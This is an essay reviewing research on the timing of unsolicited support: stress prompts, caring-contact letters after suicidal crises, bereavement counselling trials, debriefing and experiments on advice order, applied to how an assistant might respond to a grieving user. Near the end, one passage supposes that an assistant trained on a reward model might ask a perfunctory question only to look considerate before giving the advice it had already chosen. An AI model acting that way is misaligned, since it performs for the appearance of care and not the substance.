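Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, built this idea into an app for eight Japanese adults who often felt stressed. At three fixed times a day, the app asked them to rate their stress from 0 to 100. It recommended controlled breathing for ratings of 40–59, mindfulness for 60–79 and muscle relaxation for 80 or above. It offered exercises that took more thought only in the evening, and chose between them according to how busy people had expected to be that day.

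Six of the eight participants found the programme useful, but seven disagreed that the prompts came at appropriate times. Some did the breathing and relaxation exercises without a recommendation, which suggests they wanted the exercises but preferred to choose when to do them. A single satisfaction score would not show that people can value a programme but dislike its timing.

The evidence that the programme reduced stress is weak. Across participants, stress was statistically significantly lower in the period with exercises than in the initial period without them, but the average fell only from 42.3 to 41.3, and no individual's change was significant. Two people's averages rose, one of them from 41 to 64. Stress fell from about 48 just before an exercise to about 42 just after it. But Oba and colleagues had no comparable moments without an exercise, so some of that fall may be the same natural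 recovery that followed withheld prompts in the Swiss study.

*Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* describes a larger, planned trial that would assign 210 adults to stress support at detected moments or to an active control condition. The trial will isolate the effect of timing only if the control group gets the same support at other times.

### Letters to people who had refused treatment

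A system that offers support only to people who say they need it will miss those who have stopped talking to anyone. Psychiatrists faced this problem before phones could send prompts. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) followed 3,005 people admitted to nine San Francisco psychiatric units between 1969 and 1974 because they were depressed or suicidal. A month after discharge, 843 of them had declined further treatment or given it up. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of these people to receive letters and 454 to receive none.

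Each letter came from the staff member who had interviewed the patient in hospital, usually for two to four hours. Staff wrote that they hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear back if the patient wished to write. They did not ask for information or recommend treatment. They typed each letter individually, varied the wording and responded to anything the patient had written. They sent each patient 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often.

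After two years, seven people in the letter group had died by suicide (1.8%), compared with 16 in the group without letters (3.5%). If the letters caused the whole difference, they prevented one death for about every 58 people in the letter group. The gap then narrowed to 15 deaths versus 21 after five years, and 25 versus 26 after fifteen.

The result is encouraging but fragile. The two-year difference was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.043), which tests for benefit but not harm. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Over the full five years of letters, the difference was not significant. Motto and Bostrom don't explain why the groups were unequal in size. They counted anyone who received any letters as part of the letter group. If they excluded people assigned to that group whom they could never reach, the two groups may not have been fully comparable.

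About a quarter of the 389 people in the group wrote back approvingly. Eleven asked for the letters to stop, and the staff stopped sending them. One person wrote, "After I threw the last letter out I wished I hadn't." Anyone judging by this person's first reaction would have counted the letter as unwelcome.

Later studies had mixed results. *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2020) randomly assigned 1,318 psychiatric inpatients to usual care or to 13 emails over two years. Three people in the email group and seven in the usual-care group died by suicide, too few to tell whether the emails helped, and hospital readmissions did not differ significantly. *Can postdischarge follow-up contacts prevent suicide and suicidal behavior*, a review that also covers phone calls and visits, counted five studies with a significant reduction in suicidal behaviour, four with mixed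 results and two that found no preventive effect. According to *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students*, some data show fewer self-reported suicide attempts after a year, but the evidence on deaths and hospital visits is mixed.

MDedge's *What Effect Can Caring Message Intervention Have* reports that letters to US veterans were not associated with deaths or suicide-related events, but that veterans who received them used more outpatient mental-health care. Similarly, in San Francisco, patients or their families sometimes asked the letter-writers for help getting back into treatment. Some had felt too embarrassed to ask because they had previously refused treatment, and the letters gave them someone to ask when they were ready.

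### Contact that asks for nothing

Clinicians now call messages of this kind caring contacts. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* describes them as expressing concern without making demands, and even a request to use services or practise self-care counts as a demand. By that standard, "I hope this week has been manageable; there's no need to reply" is a caring contact. "Have you thought about seeing a counsellor?" doesn't qualify, even if asked gently, because it is advice.

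The difference affects how receptive a person must be to benefit from the message. A suggestion to phone a friend can help only if she has the energy to phone and a friend who is free. In the Swiss study, participants who did not follow the prompts gave reasons such as having no time or thinking nobody was available. If she receives a letter that contains no request, she only has to read it, and she can do that days later. This may be why Motto and Bostrom could send letters on a fixed schedule without knowing how anyone felt that day.

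The idea that the letters worked because they made no demands is still a guess. The trial had no third group whose letters recommended treatment, so it can't separate the effect of asking for nothing from the effect of hearing from someone at all. Motto and Bostrom describe an earlier programme that used home visits to persuade people to accept treatment after a suicide attempt. Acceptance rose from 43% to 53%, but repeated suicidal behaviour did not fall significantly. Personal contact is not reliably protective either. In another programme, volunteers kept up a relationship with 200 patients for two years. The patients' depression and relationships improved, but their suicide rate was no lower than in a control group.

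The same words might not mean the same thing coming from an assistant. Motto and Bostrom thought that the letters helped by making people feel connected to someone who cared about them, and each writer had met the recipient. A message that software sends on a schedule gives people less reason to feel that. It may also resemble the emails companies send to win back lapsed customers, which often sound just as warm. If the bereaved woman received "thinking of you" at six weeks, she might reasonably doubt that anyone was thinking of her.

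A developer trying this would have to keep hidden requests out of the message. A link to a grief course turns it into advice, and measuring success by whether the user opens the app turns it into marketing. The user would also need an easy way to stop the messages, as the letter recipients had, and preferably a choice about whether to receive them at all. Motto and Bostrom's patients had refused treatment, and the researchers accepted that refusal, but the trial doesn't show how people would react to messages from a company they had used once to write an email.

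### When danger to life overrides reluctance

Holding back is harder to defend when someone may die, because the threshold from the cost-benefit rule, c/(b + c), falls as the benefit b grows relative to the harm c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing a death is worth 100,000 on the scale where the funeral checklist is worth 10, and that mentioning a crisis line saves one in a hundred of the people who would otherwise die that night. The benefit of mentioning it to one of those people is then 1,000. The threshold is about 4% if an unneeded mention does 40 units of harm, and about 0.1% if the mention is one short sentence that does only 1 unit.

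The wording therefore matters as much as the decision to speak. An assistant can add a line about immediate help and continue the conversation even if many of its alarms are false. Abandoning the conversation and repeating a phone number does more harm when the alarm is false, so it requires stronger evidence of danger.

Belonging to a high-risk group is not enough evidence by itself. In Motto and Bostrom's trial, 10 of the 454 people who received no letters died by suicide in the first year, an average of about one death per 16,600 person-days, which is well below even the lower threshold. A recent loss or a past hospital stay would not justify raising the subject in every conversation, but a person's statement that she intends to kill herself tonight makes the probability much higher. When the words are ambiguous, as they would be if the bereaved woman wrote that she wanted to be with her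 father, asking her directly what she means would do little harm compared with guessing wrong.

The trials of timed prompts can't show where this exception begins, because some excluded the people it concerns. The Swiss study excluded applicants with suicidal thoughts above a set level, as well as another person who expressed such thoughts at the first meeting. It found that people prefer prompts after they say that talking would help, which supports asking whether it would help before suggesting a phone call to a friend. But the finding doesn't justify staying silent if someone in danger answers no, since a person who has decided to die may see no point in talking.

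Telling her about help when she is reluctant to hear about it is also a much smaller step than treating her after she has refused treatment. An assistant can tell her how to reach someone immediately, and ask whether she is safe, without booking an appointment or messaging her sister. Contacting other people against her wishes would need a separate justification, because a mistake could violate her privacy and make her less willing to say anything next time.

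## Trials of help after bereavement

Most people in the bereaved woman's position are in pain but not in danger, and most recover without professional help. For the minority who don't, a counsellor's name could matter a great deal. Researchers have run well over a hundred randomized trials of counselling, support groups and other help after a death. These trials give fairly good evidence about who benefits and much weaker evidence about when to offer help.

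### How prolonged grief disorder differs from ordinary grief

Grief usually eases over months or years. *Interventions to Enhance Adaptation to Bereavement* (Schut and Stroebe, 2005) cites a study in which 42% of widowed people had at least mild depression four to six months after the death, compared with 10% of married people. After two years, the figure for widowed people had fallen to 27%.

Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis for intense, disabling grief that persists. Its core symptoms are longing for the dead person and preoccupation with them. The two main diagnostic manuals set different minimum durations, as Gelmez, Licht-Handler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prolonged grief disorder in end-of-life care*. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires symptoms to last at least six months after the death, while the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR requires twelve.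 The grief must also impair the person's life and go well beyond the norms of their culture or religion.

Estimates of how many bereaved people develop the disorder vary. One review that Gelmez and colleagues cite put the figure at 9.8%, and another put it at 13% across 16 countries. A German study found only 4.2% under the ICD-11 definition and 3.3% under the DSM-5-TR definition. Many estimates come from questionnaires, which may count people a clinician would not diagnose.

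The time limit matters because many people improve between six months and a year. *Effectiveness of Empower-Grief for Relatives of Palliative Care Patients* cites a sample of caregivers in which 40% had prolonged grief at six months, 28% at 13 months and 27% at 18 months. Some of the people who qualified at six months were probably still recovering normally, if slowly.

Nobody can diagnose prolonged grief disorder in the first weeks after a death, however intense the grief, but some warning signs appear early. Gelmez and colleagues report that severe grief or depression before the death is strongly associated with prolonged grief afterwards, and several studies of family caregivers found a higher risk among spouses. A chatbot would have this information only if the user mentioned it.

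### The case against offering help to everyone

Schut and Stroebe sorted bereavement programmes by whom they served: anyone bereaved, people at high risk (for example, after a homicide), and people whose grief had already become complicated. In their first review, in 2001, they found hardly any evidence for programmes open to everyone. Most studies of treatment for complicated grief found lasting but often modest benefits. By 2005 they had found 30 newer studies, but only seven met their standards for design, and the overall pattern was the same.

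They concluded that services should generally not use outreach, which means contacting bereaved people to offer a programme instead of waiting for them to ask. They also concluded that help soon after a death may interfere with "natural" grieving. An assistant that volunteers a counsellor's name on the first night goes against both conclusions, if only in a small way.

The evidence for these warnings is weaker than their influence might suggest, because it comes mostly from comparisons between studies. Four of the newer studies tested programmes open to anyone bereaved, and three of those four took only people who had asked for help. Results were generally better than in the older studies, which had relied on outreach. But the newer programmes also started later, several months or even years after the death, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the better results came from asking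 for help or from waiting. People who ask may also be suffering more, which leaves them more room to improve.

Schut and Stroebe's *Effects of Support, Counselling and Therapy Before and After the Loss* (2010) offers explanations for why unrequested help so often fails. Many of the people who accept it would have coped anyway. People in emotional turmoil are also likely to say yes to an offer, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they need help. Any assistant that asks before helping has the same problem, because a truthful yes shows only that the person is willing.

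A second possibility is that the help interferes with recovery or with other support. The researchers who ran mutual-help groups for widowers suspected that focusing the men's attention on grief had slowed their recovery. In a Dutch study, bereaved people who accepted professional help felt that their family and friends then withdrew. It is unknown whether friends would also withdraw from someone who confides in a chatbot, but the possibility is a reason for an assistant not to present itself as a substitute for them.

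Finally, many programmes assume that people have to confront a loss in order to recover, and research has not always borne this out.

None of this would be visible in clients' ratings. Schut and Stroebe describe a survey of people who had received counselling from Cruse, a British bereavement charity. Six weeks after the counselling ended, 89% said they felt the loss less intensely and 85% said they found it easier to cope. But grief tends to ease over months anyway, and the survey had no comparison group. Bereaved people can be satisfied with help that did nothing, much as a prompt sent at someone's lowest point can seem to have cheered them up when they would have felt better without it.

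### Severity of grief and time since the death

Currier, Neimeyer and Berman (2008) pooled 61 controlled studies in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Bereaved Persons*. On average, people who received help were slightly better off than the comparison groups when the help ended, but at follow-up the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between programmes, depending on whom they accepted.

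*The Efficacy of Bereavement Interventions* (Avis, Missler and colleagues, 2025) reports these results alongside those of a 2011 meta-analysis by Wittouck and colleagues, which covered randomized trials aimed at complicated grief. The table gives benefits in standard deviations, so a negative number means people who received help did worse.

| Meta-analysis | Who received help | End of treatment | Follow-up |
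|---|---|---|---|
| Currier and colleagues | Anyone bereaved | Not significant | Not significant |
| Currier and colleagues | People at high risk | 0.14 | Not significant |
| Currier and colleagues | People with marked difficulties | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Wittouck and colleagues | Prevention, mostly bereaved people in general | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| Wittouck and colleagues | Treatment of complicated grief | 0.53 | 1.38 |

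The figures from the 2008 meta-analysis appear to be differences between treated and untreated groups. *Grief Therapy*, an article that draws on the same meta-analysis, presents them this way, which fits the design of the studies. Avis and colleagues instead call them "within-group" effects, which would mean change from people's own starting scores. Such figures would include natural recovery and overstate the benefit of treatment. *Grief Therapy* also reports that people with marked difficulties improved more with treatment than similar people did without it.

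Programmes offered to all bereaved people did poorly largely because the comparison groups got better. Currier and colleagues found no sign that the average untreated person deteriorated, so a programme had to improve on the recovery people were already making without it.

Time since the death, by contrast, had little relation to outcome. The pooled data supported neither some earlier reviewers' argument that early help was important nor Schut and Stroebe's warning against it. But the average programme began 14 months after the death, later than even DSM-5-TR requires for a diagnosis, so these data can't settle whether giving someone a counsellor's name is useful on the first night or in week six.

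Early help may work for the people who need it even though programmes for everyone have failed. Suppose that 10 of every 100 newly bereaved people will have lasting difficulties, and that counselling improves their outcome by half a standard deviation but does nothing for the other 90. The average benefit across all 100 is 0.05 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and bereavement trials are far smaller. We would therefore expect a result close to zero whether early counselling helps a minority or nobody. In both cases, though, most of the people who received it would have gained nothing.

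### What the reviews of 2025 and 2026 add

Avis and colleagues conducted an umbrella review of 33 reviews published between January 2001 and October 2021. Seven supported bereavement programmes without reservation, and two found no good evidence for them. The other 24 found qualified support, such as benefits only for some people or only for a short time.

The most consistent condition was severity. Reviews generally reported better results when programmes took people who were more distressed or whose grief had become complicated. However, two reviews of help after a suicide found some benefit for ordinary grief but less or none for complicated grief.

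The reviews differed on whether help works better soon after a death or later. One meta-analysis of programmes for children found a statistically non-significant trend towards better results soon after the death. Another, which covered children and adolescents, found larger effects when more time had passed, as did a meta-analysis of programmes for adults. The two meta-analyses concerning children shared 73% of their controlled studies, so their conflicting results mainly show how little can be concluded about timing from the data.

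Rosner and colleagues, who carried out the second meta-analysis of children, suggested that programmes seem to work better after a wait because children who enter one two years after a death are more likely to still be struggling and need help. If that is right, waiting is useful only because it shows who has not recovered, and a service that could identify those people sooner could help them sooner with no loss of benefit.

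Avis and colleagues rated the quality of 25 of the 33 reviews "critically low", and the better reviews tended to draw more cautious conclusions. Six of the seven reviews that gave unreserved support included studies without control groups, a serious flaw in grief research.

The newest large review is somewhat more encouraging. Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione (2026), in *Care of Bereaved Persons*, examined 169 randomized trials. They found moderately strong evidence that individual psychotherapy reduces grief, depression and the symptoms of grief disorder. They had less confidence that expert-led groups or extra contact with health-care providers reduce depression. For other kinds of help, including peer support, self-help and writing, the evidence was conflicting, showed no benefit or was too weak to judge. A psychiatrist who rated the review for fellow clinicians objected that it lumps normal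 and pathological grief together and does not address why normal grief should need treatment.

The review grew out of a report for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body. In a draft summary, AHRQ's *Interventions to Improve Care of Bereaved Persons*, the reviewers detected no effect of when help began, but their analyses were limited and they rated the evidence insufficient. They had low, though slightly greater, confidence that depression falls further after help in people with more complicated grief.

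The draft also lists no studies that measured unintended consequences of psychotherapy for bereaved people. The trials therefore estimate the benefit in the cost-benefit rule but provide almost no data on the harm.

### Online help in the first months

A rule of waiting six months after a death before offering help would have excluded the participants in one of the more successful programmes. *An internet-based self-help intervention for older adults after marital bereavement*, the plan for a later trial, describes an online programme that Litz and colleagues tested with 84 people three to six months after a loss. Over about six weeks, participants worked through 18 sessions on looking after themselves, seeing other people again and pursuing goals. A therapist phoned them at the start and sent occasional short emails. The programme included no structured exercises for revisiting the death.

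Litz and colleagues' programme reduced prolonged grief by 1.10 standard deviations, depression by 0.71 and anxiety by 0.51. These effects are very large, but the trial had only 84 participants, and they would probably shrink in a bigger one. Litz and colleagues called the programme an "indicated" intervention, the usual term for one aimed at people who already have marked symptoms. The result is therefore consistent with the finding on severity, and it suggests that services can identify some of the people who need help well before they qualify for a diagnosis under DSM-5-TR.

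Online programmes can also work with less human involvement. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for Family Bereavement Care* describes a Dutch trial during the COVID-19 pandemic in which 21 people took an eight-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy without a therapist's guidance. Their grief and post-traumatic symptoms fell compared with those of 32 people on a waiting list. But a meta-analysis covered by Avis and colleagues found that web-based programmes reduced depression more when they gave people personal feedback.

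Gelmez and colleagues describe a trial of My Grief, an app for bereaved parents with exercises, information and a way to track grief daily. Participants who had used the app for three months said it would have been more helpful at the beginning of their grief. They were speaking in hindsight and had kept using the app, so their answers don't show that they would have opened it in the first week. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that early help is generally an intrusion.

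### An unrequested letter two weeks after a death

Almost all of these trials tested a course of several sessions. A French study of condolence letters comes closest to testing a single unrequested message. *Effect of a condolence letter on grief symptoms among relatives* (Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and colleagues, 2017) enrolled 242 people who had just lost a relative in one of 22 intensive care units. For 123 of them, chosen at random, the doctor and nurse in charge wrote a letter by hand and posted it 15 days after the death. The letter named the person who had died, gave a personal impression of them, acknowledged the relative, expressed sympathy and offered help.

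Relatives seemed to like the letters. Fifty of the 123 thanked the staff, and nobody complained.

After one month, the relatives who had been sent a letter scored no better than the comparison group on the trial's main measure, a combined scale of anxiety and depression. After six months, they did worse on several other measures. Symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress affected 52.4% of them, compared with 37.1% of the comparison group, and symptoms of depression affected 36.6%, compared with 24.7%. If the letter caused the whole difference in post-traumatic symptoms, it harmed about one recipient in seven.

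That is a large effect for a single kind letter, and there are reasons to doubt it. The six-month results were secondary measures, and the researchers tested several of them, so the difference in complicated grief could have been due to chance. More than a fifth of the relatives had also dropped out by six months. The cautious conclusion is that the letter did not help and may have done harm.

The trial is still a reason to be cautious about relying on feedback. A system that learned from replies would have counted these letters as a clear success, because they drew 50 messages of thanks and no complaints. A possible problem emerged only when recipients were compared, six months later, with people who had received no letter.

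The San Francisco letters to psychiatric patients had a more promising early result, but each patient received a long series of letters that recommended nothing, while each French relative received one letter that included an offer of help. The recipients and outcomes also differed, so comparing the trials can't show which feature mattered. The French trial also can't show that 15 days was the wrong moment, because no letter was sent at any other time.

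*Bereavement interventions to support informal caregivers in the intensive care unit* (Moss, Wollny and colleagues, 2021) found only two other randomized trials of support after deaths in intensive care. In one, a researcher visited or phoned relatives about four weeks after the death and invited them to tell the story of it. In the other, relatives could be present while doctors tested for brain death. Neither trial showed a benefit, but the storytelling trial had only 32 participants, so it could have missed a substantial benefit.

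A later trial, in which support began earlier, had a better outcome. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Three step support strategy reduces prolonged grief in relatives after death*, intensive care staff held structured conversations with relatives before, during and after the death, and this reduced prolonged grief compared with the staff's usual best care. The relatives had not asked for this support. Early, unrequested support can evidently help when it comes from people already looking after the family, though the trial can't separate the effect of timing from that of the relationship.

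### Debriefing and psychological first aid

The best-known case of early help that failed is single-session debriefing after trauma. A counsellor meets someone soon after a frightening event, takes them through what happened and how they felt, and explains common reactions, with the aim of preventing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The Cochrane review *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) found no evidence that debriefing prevented PTSD, and recommended that services stop making it compulsory.

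One trial in that review, with burn patients, suggested that debriefing can do harm. Thirteen months after the injury, 26% of those who were debriefed had PTSD, compared with 9% of those who were not. By chance, the debriefing group had more severe burns and more initial distress, so debriefing may not have caused the whole difference. Researchers have suggested that going over the event so soon strengthens the memory of it, or teaches people to see ordinary reactions as symptoms.

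The debriefing trials complicate the standard advice to explore before problem-solving, although a death is not always traumatic in this sense and typing to a chatbot is not a session with a counsellor. An assistant can explore by asking the bereaved woman what she needs tonight. Asking her to describe how her father died, and how she felt when she heard, is closer to debriefing, which she did not come for.

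Psychological first aid is the approach that many disaster agencies now recommend instead. The World Health Organization's 2011 guide for field workers gives it three steps:

1. **Look.** Check for danger, for urgent practical needs and for people in serious distress.
2. **Listen.** Approach the person, ask about their needs and concerns, and help them to feel calm, without pressing them to talk.
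3. **Link.** Help with those needs, give information, and put the person in touch with family and services.

In this sequence, the helper asks what the person is worried about before giving information and referrals. "Listen" means only that the helper makes room for the person to talk, without trying to draw them out. An assistant could easily do both.

The evidence that the sequence works is poor. In 2014, Dieltjens and colleagues searched the literature systematically and found no controlled studies on which to base guidelines. A later trial in Sierra Leone showed that training improves health workers' knowledge of psychological first aid, but this doesn't show that survivors recover better. The case for the method rests on expert agreement and on the failure of debriefing. Nobody has shown that listening before linking produces better outcomes than doing both at once.

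### What bereaved people call helpful

In *Social Support for the Bereaved*, Lehman, Ellard and Wortman (1986) asked people who had lost a spouse or child in a road crash four to seven years earlier what others had said or done that helped. They valued contact with people who had been through something similar and chances to express their feelings. The remarks they found unhelpful were often advice or encouragement to recover faster than they were ready to.

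Lehman and colleagues also asked people who had not been bereaved what they would say to someone who had, and most knew what was helpful. The researchers inferred that people give bad support less because they don't know what helps than because facing someone in grief makes them tense, which pushes them towards advice and cheerfulness.

These memories were years old and concerned sudden, violent deaths. They also don't separate the content of advice from its timing. Someone who resented being told at the funeral to join a support group might have welcomed the same suggestion later, and the interviews can't show how often that happened.

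Bereaved people sometimes welcome advice. A meta-analysis that Gelmez and colleagues discuss found that people who used online bereavement support valued having access to a supportive community at any time and finding advice on coping. Insensitive comments in unmoderated forums upset them. However, these users had sought the coping advice, which makes it quite different from unsolicited advice. The general research on unsolicited advice addresses this difference.

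Bereaved people sign up once for Grief Coach, a text-message programme now called Help Texts, and then receive tips, information and reminders tailored to their relationship with the person who died. The programme runs for 13 months because US hospices funded by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must offer families bereavement care for that long. Friends and relatives can also sign up for messages on how to support the bereaved person, and 39% of users enrolled someone.

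Levesque, Lunardini and colleagues (2025), in *Grief Coach, a Text-Based Grief Support Intervention*, followed the first 350 subscribers from hospices. After 13 months, 86% were still enrolled. Of the 154 active subscribers surveyed, 100 replied, and 73 of them called the programme very helpful. The views of the other 250 subscribers are unknown. In a British group of 4,000, 85% were still enrolled after a year, and 95% of those who answered a survey found the messages at least moderately helpful.

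Staying enrolled is weak evidence of benefit. Gelmez and colleagues point out that the figures include everyone who had not unsubscribed or become unreachable, whether or not they read anything. The study of hospice families also had no comparison group, and the condolence letters show why a warm reception can't replace one. Grief Coach does show that many bereaved people who agree once to a steady series of messages will let it continue for over a year. As with the San Francisco letters, people can also leave a text until they feel ready to read it.

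### From courses of therapy to one sentence

All of these trials concern time since the death, which changes what a person is likely to need. Receptivity is different because it can change within an evening. Eight months after her father's death, the woman might have prolonged grief disorder, want treatment for it, and still resent a chatbot for raising the subject while she is planning her daughter's birthday. In the first week it is too early to diagnose her, but she might ask at two in the morning whether there is anyone she could talk to. Six months is a reasonable point to start considering a diagnosis, but it doesn't help an assistant judge which conversation, or which part of one, is right for mentioning it.

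To separate the effect of when a programme starts from the effect of when each message arrives, researchers would have to randomize both. They could assign people with equally severe grief to start the same programme at two months or at eight, and randomize the timing of each message within it. Trials with a waiting list already randomize who starts first, but they usually compare the groups before the second has had any treatment, so they can't show whether early help works better than late help.

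Naming a counsellor in one sentence is also far less help than the average programme in the 2008 meta-analysis, which had eight sessions. The sentence changes the woman's outcome only if she remembers the name, makes contact and turns out to need the help, so both its benefit and its harm are probably much smaller than those of a programme. The poor results of programmes offered to everyone don't make the sentence useless, but they make it hard to argue that most newly bereaved users lose anything important if the assistant leaves it out. If she asks for a name, the assistant should give one as readily on the first night as in the eighth month, because the warnings about outreach don't apply to a request.

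The trials offer almost no guidance on practical help. Schut and Stroebe left out support from funeral directors, doctors and clergy because nobody had tested it adequately. A funeral checklist is that kind of support. Avis and colleagues suggest that practical help and information may suit people with uncomplicated grief better than therapy does. The deadlines on the checklist are a better guide to when to offer this help than any trial of counselling.

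Gelmez and colleagues describe the four-level pyramid of needs that Irish services use, which fits the evidence on severity reasonably well. Everyone bereaved needs compassion and acknowledgement of the death. Some also need organized support such as a peer group, fewer need counselling, and a small number need specialist therapy. An assistant following this model would express sympathy to every bereaved user and mention therapy when a user describes grief that has lasted many months and still keeps her from working or seeing friends.

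Time since the death would be a poor trigger on its own for an assistant to mention treatment. If about one bereaved person in ten develops the disorder, an automatic message about treatment at six months would go to nine people who don't have it for every one who does. Asking first how the person has been would reduce the number of unneeded messages, but it would amount to screening, and screening for grief has hardly been studied. The AHRQ reviewers found five studies, none of which tested whether screening improved people's outcomes, and they found too little evidence to say when to screen.

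## Studies of advice between people

Bereaved people often remember advice as the wrong thing to have said, but it is unclear from their memories whether the problem was the wording or the timing. Communication researchers have studied smaller exchanges, mostly between friends, in which one person mentions a problem and the other responds. In an experiment, they can change when the advice comes while keeping its wording the same. Most participants are students with everyday troubles, and many only read a scenario, so the findings are better evidence of how people judge advice than of how someone in acute distress would take it.

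### How soon people give advice

Feng and Magen (2016), in *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions*, asked 117 students, and then 70 adults from the general population, to imagine friends telling them about eight upsetting situations without asking for advice. Participants typed what they would say, and about 70% of these first replies contained advice. When one friend complained of a tedious job she couldn't afford to lose, one participant answered, "You should quit." Students advised close friends more often (76.5% of replies) than less close ones (64.7%).

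The written format probably inflates these figures, because participants couldn't ask questions before replying. Live conversations give a better estimate. In *Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends*, MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2016) had 359 pairs of friends talk in a laboratory for up to 15 minutes. They chose a real problem that one friend had and the pair had not yet discussed, and told the other friend to bring it up naturally. They didn't tell anyone to give advice, but 244 of the 359 people with problems (68%) reported receiving some. That figure includes advice they had asked for and advice given at any point in the conversation, so unrequested advice in the first reply was probably less common than in the scenarios.

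Feng and Magen suggest that giving advice may relieve the pressure advisers feel to help, which would mean that they give some advice early for their own sake. A language model that learns from human conversation has plenty of early advice to copy, so it is less likely to learn good timing without deliberate training.

### Wanting advice without asking for it

People can want advice without asking for it. Paik (2014) made this distinction in a study of graduate students, *The Effects of Solicitation of Advice and Want for Advice*. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* examined both asking for advice and wanting it, using a survey about advice people had recently received and a study with a written scenario. People rated unsolicited advice as less useful than solicited advice, and were less likely to follow it, but only when they had not been receptive to advice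 beforehand.

This is the most direct support in the advice literature for the idea that an assistant should estimate receptivity. The bereaved woman might be relieved to get a funeral checklist she hadn't thought to request. However, people in the survey described their receptiveness after receiving the advice, so those who found it useful may have concluded that they had wanted it all along.

Other studies of remembered advice have the same problem. In *Understanding advice in supportive interactions*, 280 people reported on a recent time someone advised them about a personal problem. *When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014) cites this study as one of several in which receptiveness was an important influence on how people responded to advice.

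In *Intrusive social support among Black and White individuals with type 2 diabetes*, people generally liked encouragement they hadn't asked for, but their reactions to unrequested information and practical help varied. An assistant can therefore offer condolences with less evidence that they are welcome than it would need to offer a checklist.

### Sympathy, then questions, then advice

In Feng's integrated model of advice-giving, the helper first offers emotional support, then asks about the problem and helps to analyse it, and only then gives advice, if advice still seems relevant. The emotional support is meant to ease the person's distress and create a supportive atmosphere. Asking about the problem lets the helper find out what the person has already tried.

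Feng first published a test of this order in 2009, with European American participants. The results largely supported it, but advice that followed questions did no better than advice without them. In Feng's doctoral dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, 431 American and 220 Chinese students read a scenario, and the results also favoured the full order.

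The 2014 experiment was larger, with 572 American and 540 Chinese students. Each read one conversation in which a friend responded to their problem, which was either failing an exam or wanting a raise in an underpaid part-time job. Feng wrote 11 versions of the friend's side, with advice alone or combined with sympathy, questions or both, in every possible order. Participants then rated the quality of the advice and their intention to follow it on seven-point scales.

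| Element and rating | Before the advice | After the advice | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: quality | 5.74 | 5.49 | 5.15 |
| Emotional support: intention | 5.31 | 4.93 | 4.81 |
| Questions and analysis: quality | 5.76 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Questions and analysis: intention | 5.28 | 4.96 | 4.82 |

Placing either element before the advice, instead of leaving it out, raised ratings of quality by a little over half a standard deviation and ratings of intention by about 0.4. That comparison mixes the effect of including an element with the effect of its position, so the first two columns are a better test of order. Moving the questions from after the advice to before it raised quality ratings by 0.61 points, and questions asked afterwards did not raise them.

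Moving the sympathy forward added only 0.25 points, and the placement of questions could account for about half of that. Questions preceded the advice in two of the four versions with sympathy first, but in only one of the four with sympathy last. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for asking questions before advising than for sympathizing before advising, although including sympathy somewhere clearly helped.

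Feng also compared the full order with one that put questions before sympathy. The paper reports that the full order scored 5.68 against 5.14 for quality and 6.11 against 5.64 for intention, but these two pairs of figures may have been swapped. If the groups were of similar size, the printed quality scores would mean that the other two versions with sympathy before advice averaged about 6.1, well above the full order, which contradicts Feng's conclusion. Swapping the pairs makes the figures consistent, and the full order leads by about half a point either way.

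The friend's advice was the same in every version, so the experiment shows that people think better of identical advice when questions come first. It did not test whether asking questions also helps the helper decide what to recommend, as it often does in life. A reward model could learn to prefer advice that follows questions, and an assistant trained on it might ask a perfunctory question and then give the advice it would have given anyway.

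Two other features limit what an assistant's developer can take from the result. The character in each scenario said they didn't know what to do, so the advice was effectively solicited, and the problems were mild. Feng expects the first two steps to matter more when nobody has asked for advice or the problem is more serious, but the experiment tested neither case.

There is less evidence from natural conversation about the order in which advice is given. *Advice in Interaction* (2019) analysed natural conversations between friends, with 165 recipients, and examined both the amount of advice and other problem-solving and where it came in the conversation. Advice, planning and requests all affected how recipients responded. But friends choose when to speak, and those who wait may also be better listeners, so only an experiment can isolate the effect of timing.

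### Why unwelcome advice fails

Advice can imply that the recipient is not competent to handle the problem, and it can seem to limit her freedom to choose. Researchers call both threats to "face", the image of oneself that a person wants others to respect. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* found that the threat to freedom helped explain why unsolicited advice did worse than solicited advice.

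MacGeorge and colleagues measured both threats right after the real conversations. They asked whether the advice had implied that the recipient lacked ability and whether it had left her free to do what she wanted, then combined the answers with a measure of warmth into a politeness score. A separate content score covered whether the advice would work, was feasible, had few drawbacks and matched what the recipient already planned.

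When politeness was one standard deviation higher, recipients rated the advice 0.71 standard deviations better and their own ability to cope 0.51 higher, but they were no more likely to intend to follow it. When the content score was one standard deviation higher, their intention to follow the advice was 0.75 standard deviations stronger, but content did not predict either of the other two ratings. Recipients rated everything in one sitting, so goodwill towards a friend may have inflated these associations.

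If the pattern is real, tactless advice can make people feel worse without making them less likely to act on it. Research on advice would often miss that harm. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that studies usually measure whether people use advice and less often measure how they feel afterward.

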